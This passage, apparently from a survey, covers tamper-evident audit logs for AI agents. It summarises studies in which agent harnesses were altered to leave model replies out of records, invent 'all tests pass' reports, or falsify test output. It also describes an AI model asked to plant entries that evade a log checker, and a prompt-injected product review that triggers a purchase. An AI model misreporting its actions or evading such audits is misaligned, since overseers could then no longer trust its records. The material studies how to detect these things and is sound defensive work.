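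Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. They recommend keeping separate records of who gave the agent its authority and where each piece of content came from. For the unwanted purchase, the first record identifies Dana and the operator, and the second identifies the review. If a log combines the two, it can look as though Dana ordered the purchase.

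A good log can show that the review reached the model before the purchase and that no instruction from Dana mentioned the item. With a TLS proof, it can also show that the shop's server sent the review and that the agent's operator did not invent it afterwards as an excuse.

But the proof identifies the server, not the author. The shop may know only that an account with a throwaway email address posted the review, and the author may live in another country. The author also never signed anything or made a deposit in the accountable system, so witnesses cannot send the author a challenge and the system has no deposit to take as a penalty.

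The log also does not prove that the review caused the purchase, since the model might have made the same mistake without it. Investigators could run the model many times with and without the review and compare how often it buys the item. A large difference would be strong evidence that the review was a cause, but it would not prove what happened in the original run. The provider may also have changed the model since then.

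The agent may not count as faulty. If its program passes web text to a model and carries out the model's decisions, the purchase follows from the logged inputs, just as a game can respond correctly to fake mouse movements. The purchase is a violation only if the operator has a rule that forbids it. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking each action when the agent tries to use a tool, including whether the content that prompted the action was authorized to do so.

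With such a rule, an auditor can look for the check in the log. If the agent made the purchase without the check, the operator's software broke its own rule. If the check allowed a product review to trigger a payment, the fault is in the rule, and the auditor can hold the operator responsible even if nobody finds out who wrote the review.

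## 2025 to 2026: AI agents whose own software writes the log

An auditor who wants to know whether Dana's agent made a required check before paying has to look in the agent's log. In most AI agents, the program that writes this log, which developers call the harness, also runs the agent. The AI model only produces text, and the harness does everything else.

Pirch and colleagues describe the loop that such programs follow. The harness sends the model a list of messages containing its own instructions and Dana's request. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a request to load a web page, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the list back. The loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches a step limit.

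Everything the model reads or does therefore passes through the harness, which also saves a record of the run. In PeerReview, B has to log its dealings with A because A holds authenticators that B signed. A program on Dana's computer that opens a file or runs a command keeps no signed authenticators from the harness. If the harness leaves a tool call out of its record, usually nobody else has a signature that would reveal the omission.

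### Sealing the log

Developers can protect an agent's log with the same hash chains and signatures as any other log. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) built a recorder that intercepts each tool call and logs the action the model proposed, any rule checks and human approval, what actually ran, and what changed as a result. Each entry also identifies the sources the agent used, the software versions and any other agent that delegated the task.

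The entries form a hash chain. After a fixed number of entries, typically 100 in their tests, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over the batch. It then combines the tree's root M_t with the result for the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1)).

The recorder posts R_t to a public blockchain. Two companies in a dispute can then check an entry against a value that neither controls, without first agreeing on whose server to trust.

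Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries in four ways, each at ten different positions. The table gives the share of attempts that each version of the system detected:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Plus Merkle trees | Plus blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
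| Showing different people different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. None of the versions raised a false alarm. The full system added about 48 microseconds per entry, and the researchers estimate that posting the results for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on Ethereum.

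The perfect scores are to be expected, because a correct implementation has to catch any change to an entry it has already hashed. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. If a tool call bypasses the recorder, there is no entry to protect. The chain of R_t values would reveal a missing whole batch, but not an event that was never added to a batch. An attacker who takes over the computer can also make the recorder seal false new entries.

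If a harness hid four of the agent's five visits to the shop's page from the recorder, the hash chain, Merkle tree and blockchain value would still be valid. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, also defines a hash-chained log format for agents, with optional signatures. Neither the hash chain nor the signatures would reveal the four missing visits.

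### Measuring what a log leaves out

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures of how much a log captures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Relevant actions include tool calls, file operations, database queries and approvals. Record fidelity measures whether the log has enough detail about them:

action coverage rate = recorded relevant actions / all relevant actions

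record fidelity = the average, over all recorded relevant actions, of (needed details in the log / needed details).

Suppose an agent takes ten relevant actions and its log lists eight. To reconstruct an action, an auditor needs five details: the tool, its input, its output, who requested the action and who approved it. Four entries contain all five details, and the other four contain only the name of the tool. The coverage rate is 8/10, or 0.8, and the fidelity is

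(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.6.

Nian and colleagues use two numbers because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might list every database query but omit what the agent asked for and what it received. They rate integrity separately, on a scale from no protection to digital signatures, so a log could reach the highest level of integrity while covering only a tenth of the agent's actions. A signature added later can't show that nobody changed the log before it was signed.

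An auditor cannot calculate the coverage rate from the log alone, because the calculation requires knowing how many actions the agent actually took. If the agent took ten actions and the log lists eight, an auditor with only the log would count eight out of eight. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their measure of the stages of a run, such as retries and approvals. The measure cannot by itself distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

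They suggest that explicitly marking the start and end of each stage may help, but they treat this as an open problem. If the harness crashed halfway through a stage, the log would contain a start without an end, but the markers would not help if the harness left out both.

Nian and colleagues also discuss what an auditor can recover when the log is lost. In one of their methods, each agent's choice of words carries a hidden statistical signal, and an auditor with the right key can use it to identify which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. But it can't recover a tool call that left no trace in the text.

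### Sixteen harnesses without an outside check

In the preprint *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask whether someone who wasn't present during an agent's run can check the harness's record of it. They call a record "hearsay" when only its writer vouches for it.

One study examined sixteen open-source harnesses, most of them for programming, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log to which the harness only added entries, and one of these also computed a checksum over its own log. The other thirteen had neither feature.

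An AI model made these assessments by reading the source code, and it had to quote a file and line for each one. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. Human annotators checked a sample of the first model's work, but only for other properties of the harnesses. The survey leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues then tested what a hash chain would add. They gave one to aider, a programming agent, and altered the agent to falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph in which the model supposedly reported that every test had passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider had written.

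### Missing tool calls in real records

Dai and colleagues tested the accuracy of ordinary records by running five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of programming problems. Each harness attempted each task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, for 140 runs per model. Three of the harnesses repeated the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which added 84 runs. A program outside the harness kept its own log.

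The comparison showed that tool calls were missing from the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers had not modified. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent three at once. SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, which GPT-5.5 then sent. The saved record contains that last call but neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, either for this reason or because it had rejected a call's input.

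SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls, so their absence from the record doesn't hide a change to a file. It could still mislead an auditor. If the model tried to delete a database in a rejected reply, an auditor searching the record for such an attempt wouldn't find it.

Recording such attempts doesn't have to add much delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, their program for checking tool calls before they run. It logs blocked calls and calls awaiting approval as well as the ones it allows, and it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

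Other harnesses had smaller gaps. Aider kept some of the model's summaries of the conversation in memory and never saved them. Cline saved long tool outputs in full but shortened them to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model, so an auditor might conclude that the model had ignored a warning it never received.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with the outside log and found that 33 of them, about 9 percent, would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, so the percentage depends heavily on which harnesses are in the sample. The omissions look like side effects of how developers designed the harnesses rather than attempts to hide anything, but a reader who has only the records can't tell which ones are misleading.

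### How well readers spot a false record

Dai and colleagues tested whether three AI models and a group of human volunteers could notice inconsistencies in a log without a second log. They took 115 records from the Claude runs and made one change to a copy of each, either removing an entry, rewriting one or adding one about an event that never happened.

Clumsy changes would have been easy to find, so the researchers repeatedly improved the program that made them. By the end, Claude Sonnet 5 could pick the altered copy in only 57.5 percent of cases when it saw both versions side by side. The readers in the main test saw one copy at a time:

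| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged | Removed entries flagged | Added entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 83% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 22% | 80% |
| People, majority of three | 36.5% | 9.6% | 35% | 46% |

Gemini caught the most altered copies, but it also wrongly flagged many genuine ones. For both Gemini and Claude, the detection rate was 43.5 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. Claude is more useful because it rarely raises a false alarm, but it still missed about half of the altered records.

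Every reader found removed entries harder to spot than added ones. The difference was even clearer in the records that aider had falsified during its runs. When the researchers asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude objected to all 14 records with an invented test report, probably because they contained no output from such a test. It objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to more of the honest records than of those with a missing reply.

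Readers may not be suspicious unless prompted. When asked only what the agent had done, Claude quoted the invented test report as the agent's own words in all 14 cases.

The models were much better at finding the software fault the agent had been working on. They identified it in 74 to 91 percent of runs when they had the record, the failing test's output and the final code change. Claude identified it in 64 percent of runs without the record, so it could work out many of the answers from the test output and the code change.

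However, the models overstated how well their evidence was supported. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and label how well supported they were. Gemini labeled 96 percent of its quotations as supported by something besides the agent's own words, but a mechanical check confirmed this for only 41 percent. The corresponding figures were 87 and 69 percent for Claude, and 94 and 48 percent for DeepSeek. A confident report from an AI auditor is therefore weak evidence that the underlying record is sound.

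### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues instead propose having a second writer, outside the harness's control, record the same run. In their version, all messages between the harness and the model must pass through a proxy, which logs every request and reply. A monitor logs every program that starts, whether it reports success or failure, and every file that changes. Both write to a ledger, a hash-chained table that accepts new rows but no changes to existing ones, and a public service timestamps the latest entry.

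A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. It works with units, each of which is one piece of text from the model, the input to one tool call, or one tool output as the model received it. The comparison goes in both directions:

1. For each unit in the ledger, the program looks for the same text in the record. If the text isn't there, the harness left it out.
2. For each unit in the record, the program looks for a matching row in the ledger. If there is none, the harness invented or changed the unit.

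Each unit in the record has to match a single row, so a harness can't combine two genuine statements into a false one. The program ignores harmless differences in spacing and in how a file format represents special characters.

Suppose Dana's harness hides an earlier, lower price and adds a reassuring comment. Part of the comparison might look like this:

| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
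| Tool output: "Price: $158" | Nothing | Omission |
| Model: "Check the price again" | Nothing | Omission |
| Tool output: "Price: $194" | Tool output: "Price: $194" | Match |
| Nothing | Model: "This is today's lowest price" | Invention |

Each record format needs a short set of rules for dividing it into units. The program also needs exemptions for text that doesn't cross between harness and model in the usual way. For example, aider adds error messages that look like replies from the model, and the last tool output of a run may never reach the model. Dai and colleagues define the exemptions by where a unit occurs, not by its wording, because a dishonest harness could copy any wording that the program was known to ignore.

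### How many falsehoods the comparison found

The test on the GPT-5.5 runs was the most convincing because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before those runs. They altered copies of 66 records, and the program checked each copy without access to the original. It reported 64 of the alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions.

It also examined the 84 unaltered records. The search for invented or changed text flagged none of them. The search for omissions flagged 15, all from SWE-agent, and Dai and colleagues count these as real omissions. That is four fewer than the 19 SWE-agent runs with missing calls, possibly because GPT-5.5 sometimes resent a rejected call by itself, so the same text appeared later in the record.

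In an earlier test, the number of false alarms depended heavily on the exemptions. The program reported 109 of 115 alterations in altered copies of records from the DeepSeek runs. But with only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these contained a final tool output that the harness had never sent to the model. After the researchers added exemptions for such cases, only 1 false alarm remained. An operator who applies the method to an unfamiliar harness will probably need to make similar adjustments.

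The rules were strict enough to catch mismatched records. When Dai and colleagues compared each of 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different run, the program flagged every one. It also found all 28 falsehoods in the aider runs that had passed their own hash-chain check.

The researchers next gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that the program would miss. It made 100 attempts in two rounds. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but the original check accepted all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. This gap is serious because a sentence that was true when first written can be false when reused. For example, "All tests pass" may be true after one change to the code and false after the next.

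A stricter version of the check lets each unit in the ledger account for only one unit in the record. With a one-line repair made after the first round, it caught all 50 attempts in the second. But it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records that the original check had accepted.

### When the harness misleads the model too

The proxy records what the harness sends the model, which may be false. Dai and colleagues altered a harness called mini-SWE-agent so that, whenever a software test failed, it changed the output to report success before the output reached the model or the record. The harness's record and the proxy's log then matched, and both were wrong. An AI reader with access to the ledger accepted the false result.

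The monitor caught the deception through exit codes, the numbers programs return when they finish, which usually indicate whether they succeeded. The failed tests had returned an error code, which contradicted the reported success. The harness had a failing result to falsify in 11 of the 14 runs, and the monitor's log revealed the deception in all 11. The monitor raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

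However, an exit code reveals very little about a program's output. Suppose a program loads the shop's page and the harness changes the price from $158 to $194 before passing it on. The program returns the code for success either way, so the ledger would contain no contradiction. To catch the change, an auditor would need other evidence of what the shop sent, such as a notarized web session.

### Whose record is right

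If the ledger and the harness's record disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. PeerReview can expose a node because the node signed both contradictory statements. Here, the auditor has to trust the ledger. Someone who controlled the ledger could delete a row to make an honest harness appear to have invented a reply.

Dai and colleagues assume that the operator, who runs the ledger, is honest. They checked part of this assumption by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy was identical to the ledger's. An operator who rewrote the ledger afterwards could not change the provider's copies. But the provider sees only the traffic with its model, so its copies can't show which programs ran on the operator's computer.

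Even in this system, some parts of the record have no second writer. The program doesn't check the recorded user instructions, so a harness could change Dana's recorded limit from $200 to $250 without triggering an alarm, unless her phone had signed the original. The proxy also can't help if the harness changes a run's last tool output, because that output never goes back to the model. One of the two alterations the program missed in the GPT-5.5 test was a change of this kind.

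### Actions that bypass the ledger

The method works only if the harness has no other way to reach the model or act on its surroundings. If the harness can open a second connection, it can call a model or send an email without leaving an entry in the ledger. The two records would still match, because the action would be missing from both.

For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues isolated the harness from the network so that it could connect out only through the proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. They also gave the two parts of the ledger separate database accounts. In the earlier setup, the harness had access to the ledger's login details and could have inserted rows itself, although none of the five harnesses did.

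Such isolation is practical for a seven-minute programming task, but it is much harder for an agent that shops, sends email and uses a company's cloud services. Dana's agent needs an open connection to the shop, and the purchase takes place on the shop's computers, so a monitor on her computer might record only that a web browser was running.

Other organisations already keep records of some of these actions. The shop has a list of orders and Dana's bank has a list of payments, and the harness can't edit either. If her bank statement shows a $250 payment that is missing from the agent's record, she has found an omission without special software. But the bank can't tell her which pages the agent looked at before buying, or the reason the model gave for the purchase.

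Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest closing the remaining routes by running the program that relays tool calls in a trusted execution environment, the kind of hardware that Town Crier uses. An auditor could then check which program had been running instead of relying on the operator's word that the recorder was on. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but a stolen certification key or a connection outside the protected area could still defeat it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave building such a system to future work.

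## 2026: What an auditor may conclude when the record is silent

Even with a second writer, a record may be missing when a dispute begins, and an auditor still has to report something. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works out what auditors can conclude about companies' claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email".

Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because it leaves open which emails count, what an approval is and where the evidence would be. Zhao and colleagues therefore require four things before anyone looks at the records:

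- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, with a named writer for each, which the auditor must be able to obtain;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The idea comes from accounting, where a practitioner asked to check a company's statement must first establish that suitable criteria exist and that evidence can be obtained.

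An auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if the records show that each action complied and there is evidence that they cover every relevant action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Nian and colleagues had already used "undecidable" as a possible result for a single action. A claim about every action is harder to support, because the auditor also has to know that no relevant action is missing from the records.

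### One claim and four emails

Zhao and colleagues invented the following case for teaching and did not run an agent. A firm's agent reads a folder of documents about one legal matter, summarizes them and sends emails. The firm's policy P-7 requires a grant for every email with an attachment to an outside address. A grant is a signed permission that names the recipient and includes the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The firm claims that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 complied with P-7.

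This claim is narrower than the original sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, and one approval can cover several documents for the same recipient.

The auditor has three records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every external email and computes the hash of each attachment. They contain the following:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
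|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Reference to grant g-5531 | Approval by user Alvarez for this recipient and file | Delivery, same recipient and file | Meets P-7 |
| tx-23 | Confirmation in the agent's chat window, no grant | No matching grant | Delivery | Violates P-7 |
| tx-31 | No grant | Log for that hour missing | Delivery | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

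For tx-19, all three records agree. The server recorded Alvarez's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. This shows that one email complied, but the claim is about all the emails.

Email tx-23 went to a press address two days later. Alvarez's account confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server's log contains no grant for it. Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant. If the log is complete for the whole period when someone could have issued a suitable one, the email violated P-7 and contradicts the March claim, whatever the other emails show.

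For tx-31, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour during a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues argue that reporting a violation would be an error, because the lost log may have contained a grant. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. The server issues its grants as signed tokens, so the firm could probably settle the question if it had saved a copy of the token elsewhere.

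The fourth email is the most suspicious because the gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, but the signatures cover only the three entries that are there. No grant matches the fourth email, so if the agent sent it, the agent violated P-7. But a person may have used the same account, and the claim covers only the agent's emails. The gateway could show whether the agent sent it by recording which program connected.

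Without tx-23, the March claim would be undecidable. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every relevant delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

### Two histories with the same records

Zhao and colleagues use "world" to mean one possible history of the period, including its records. A decision rule is sound if it never calls a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.

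A lemma in the paper states that if two worlds have the same records but a claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must answer "undecidable" in both. The rule's answer depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" where it is true. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov used a similar argument to show that some fault detectors cannot exist. An auditor has an easier task than those detectors because "undecidable" is an acceptable answer.

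The lemma also limits what a tamper-evident log can establish. Suppose the agent's log lists emails a and b, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent c without a grant and left it out of the log. The signatures and the hash chain are valid in both cases. An outside party that kept a copy of the latest hash would find nothing wrong either, because the hash covers only the entries the agent submitted. A sound rule that uses only the agent's records can therefore never return "supported".

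Zhao and colleagues prove this for any case where the agent could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records. Evidence that the agent left nothing out has to come from another record, such as the outside ledger that Dai and colleagues tested.

With a gateway, an auditor can tell the two worlds apart, because the gateway's log contains c in the second. If the log also identifies the agent as the sender, and a complete grant log has no grant for c, the records contradict the claim. Proposition 1 in the paper covers this case. The email was sent, and a complete grant log would contain any grant for it, so the claim is false in every world that fits the records.

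One authenticated violation therefore refutes a claim, but supporting the claim requires records that would have revealed any violation. As with the outside ledger, an independent record is enough only if the agent cannot bypass it.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The proofs assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log or record a false approval, but never logs an action that didn't happen. Dai and colleagues showed that an agent's software can be made to invent entries, so an auditor shouldn't take for granted that every logged action happened.

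The results about support don't depend on it, because a party that can invent actions as well as omit them has more ways to make a bad history look good. The refutation of the March claim is less secure. Suppose a person sent tx-23 by hand from the shared account, and the agent's team added an entry to its log to blame the agent. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the agent had violated P-7. As with the fourth email, the gateway could prevent this by recording which program connected to it.

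The model also needs an independent writer that records events accurately. In the example, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the gateway's log. The agent's team controls neither group, but both work for the firm that made the claim. A customer who distrusts the whole firm would have to treat all three logs as the firm's own. Under the paper's result, those logs could then never support the claim, and the customer would need a record from outside the firm, perhaps from a mail provider.

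Even if the server is honest, a bug could keep a valid grant out of its log, and tx-23 would then look like a violation although it had complied. Proposition 1 requires a complete grant log, but neither the server's signatures nor the agent's can prove completeness. The auditor has to accept that the log is complete on other grounds, for example after testing the server.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method. They suggest planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some of the evidence and signing the shortened log again. Researchers could then count how often auditors reach the right verdict and how often they report a violation that didn't occur.

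### Why an approval must name the details

An approval to "send the email", with no further detail, would not be enough for P-7. The agent could ask Alvarez to approve sending a two-page summary to the firm's outside lawyer, then send the whole folder to a newspaper. The record would show "send email: approved" whichever it sent.

The paper also shows that if a policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the file, and the independent records leave out either one, no sound rule can return "supported", because the same records would also fit a case in which nobody approved those details. Nian and colleagues similarly prove that, for single actions, a policy is undecidable if a field it depends on is missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log contains.

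This affects standards now being written, such as AIMS, a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force that Zhao and colleagues examined. Its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore contain every required field and still leave the March claim undecidable.

The same draft states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". For tx-23, the agent's software wrote the only record of the approval, so even a detailed confirmation would be only as reliable as that software.

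P-7 doesn't require a separate approval for every email. People who must click "approve" fifty times a day may stop reading, and Zhao and colleagues warn that approving each action may encourage people to rely too heavily on the agent. A grant for a batch of documents is just as easy to check if it lists each one. The hash identifies the exact file but doesn't show what the file contains, so the approval screen also has to show the right document.

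### Who should bear the doubt

Zhao and colleagues leave open which side should lose when the records don't settle a claim, and whether a gap in the records can ever be treated as a breach of the policy.

Auditors have reason to leave a case undecided when records are missing, because innocent firms lose records too, for example during storage migrations. If auditors reported cases like tx-31 as violations, some of the reported violations would never have happened, and readers couldn't distinguish a proven breach from a gap in the files. Firms that expected to be found in violation for every gap would also have a reason to keep everything, including personal data they ought to delete.

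The argument for counting silence against the firm is that the firm chose how to keep its records. It could have paid for a backup, which somebody the agent harmed usually could not have done. A firm may even benefit from losing evidence. If the server's log for 6 March had also disappeared, tx-23 would be undecidable, and nothing would contradict the March claim.

An auditor can report a claim as undecidable, but a court has to rule for one side. If the person suing has to prove the violation, a missing log helps the company that lost it. Courts can correct for this with a presumption, which treats a fact as true until somebody proves otherwise. Like the blockchain penalties for absent validators, a presumption assigns a loss without proof of who was at fault.

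### Lost evidence in US courts

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with lost electronic evidence. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), a court must first find three things:

- The party should have preserved the information because it expected a lawsuit.
- It did not take reasonable steps to do so.
- Nobody can restore or replace the information through additional discovery, the process by which parties obtain evidence from each other.

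If the loss of information harms the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", in the text that the e-Discovery Team reproduces. If the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of the information, the court may go further and presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case in the other side's favour.

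*Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, reports that before the 2015 rule, four federal appeals courts, and a fifth in at least one instance, had accepted negligence as enough reason to presume that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it. The committee behind the rule explicitly meant to reject this approach, according to the National Law Review. The rule covers only electronic information, so carelessly shredding a paper log can still have worse consequences than carelessly deleting an electronic one.

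In a lawsuit over tx-31, Rule 37(e) would not penalize the firm if it lost the log in the storage migration before it had any reason to expect the suit. If a client had already threatened to sue and the firm lost the log through carelessness, the court could try to make up for the harm, perhaps by letting the client tell the jury about the loss. If a manager ordered the migration to get rid of the log, the court could presume that the log contained no grant. If a backup turned up, the court would have no reason to presume what the log contained.

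The intent requirement protects firms that are merely careless, but it requires the other side to prove why the log disappeared, often with evidence that the firm controls. The rule also seems not to cover events that the agent's software never recorded, because a party cannot lose information that never existed.

### Withheld evidence in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software. Suppose an AI agent deletes Dana's family photos and she sues its manufacturer. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must, at her request, order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

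If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Dana doesn't have to prove that the company meant to hide anything. The company can still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the agent worked properly.

This resembles a challenge in PeerReview. Dana must support her request with evidence, and the resulting presumption can be withdrawn. The court also issued the order itself, so it doesn't need to take Dana's word that the company failed to comply.

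The presumption covers only the defect. Dana still has to prove that she lost the photos and that the defect caused the loss, though the court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of such a defect. If the company hands over its evidence but the technology is too complex for her to prove her case, a separate presumption can help her if she shows that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

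The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It would not cover an overpriced printer or a firm's leaked business document. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Its original text said "after 9 December 2026", and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still has that wording. The old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered products launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the text to "after 8 December 2026". Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law.

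Read literally, the American and European rules cover different gaps in the evidence:

| What happened to the log | US Rule 37(e) | EU presumption for undisclosed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software never recorded the event | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| The company lost the log before it expected a lawsuit | Does not apply | Probably does not apply, because the company no longer has the log |
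| The company lost it carelessly after a lawsuit was likely | Allows measures to make up for the harm | Probably does not apply |
| The company destroyed it to keep it from the other side | Allows a presumption or an immediate loss | Unclear |
| The company has the log but ignores the court's order | Does not apply, because the log is not lost | Presumes a defect |

Neither rule clearly covers the first case, where a tamper-evident log is least useful. A law requiring companies to keep logs could help.

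### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, education and law enforcement, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes to a system, and to monitor how it works in use.

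The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify which actions or approvals the log must contain. It also doesn't require a second writer or a hash chain. A system could meet the requirement and still leave an auditor unable to decide a claim like the firm's.

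In July 2026, the European Union postponed these duties, which were due to start for many systems that August. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those in medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where other product laws give equivalent protection, which may reduce the requirements for some Annex I systems. The firm's email agent may not be covered, depending on what the firm uses it for.

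The Act also requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Both must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose requires it. But under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. By the time they sue, the company may have lawfully deleted the log and be unable to disclose it.

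If a company never kept the required logs, another presumption in the directive might help the claimant. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. Courts would have to decide whether Article 12 is such a rule. A log doesn't stop an agent from deleting photos, but Article 12 requires logs that help people identify dangerous situations.
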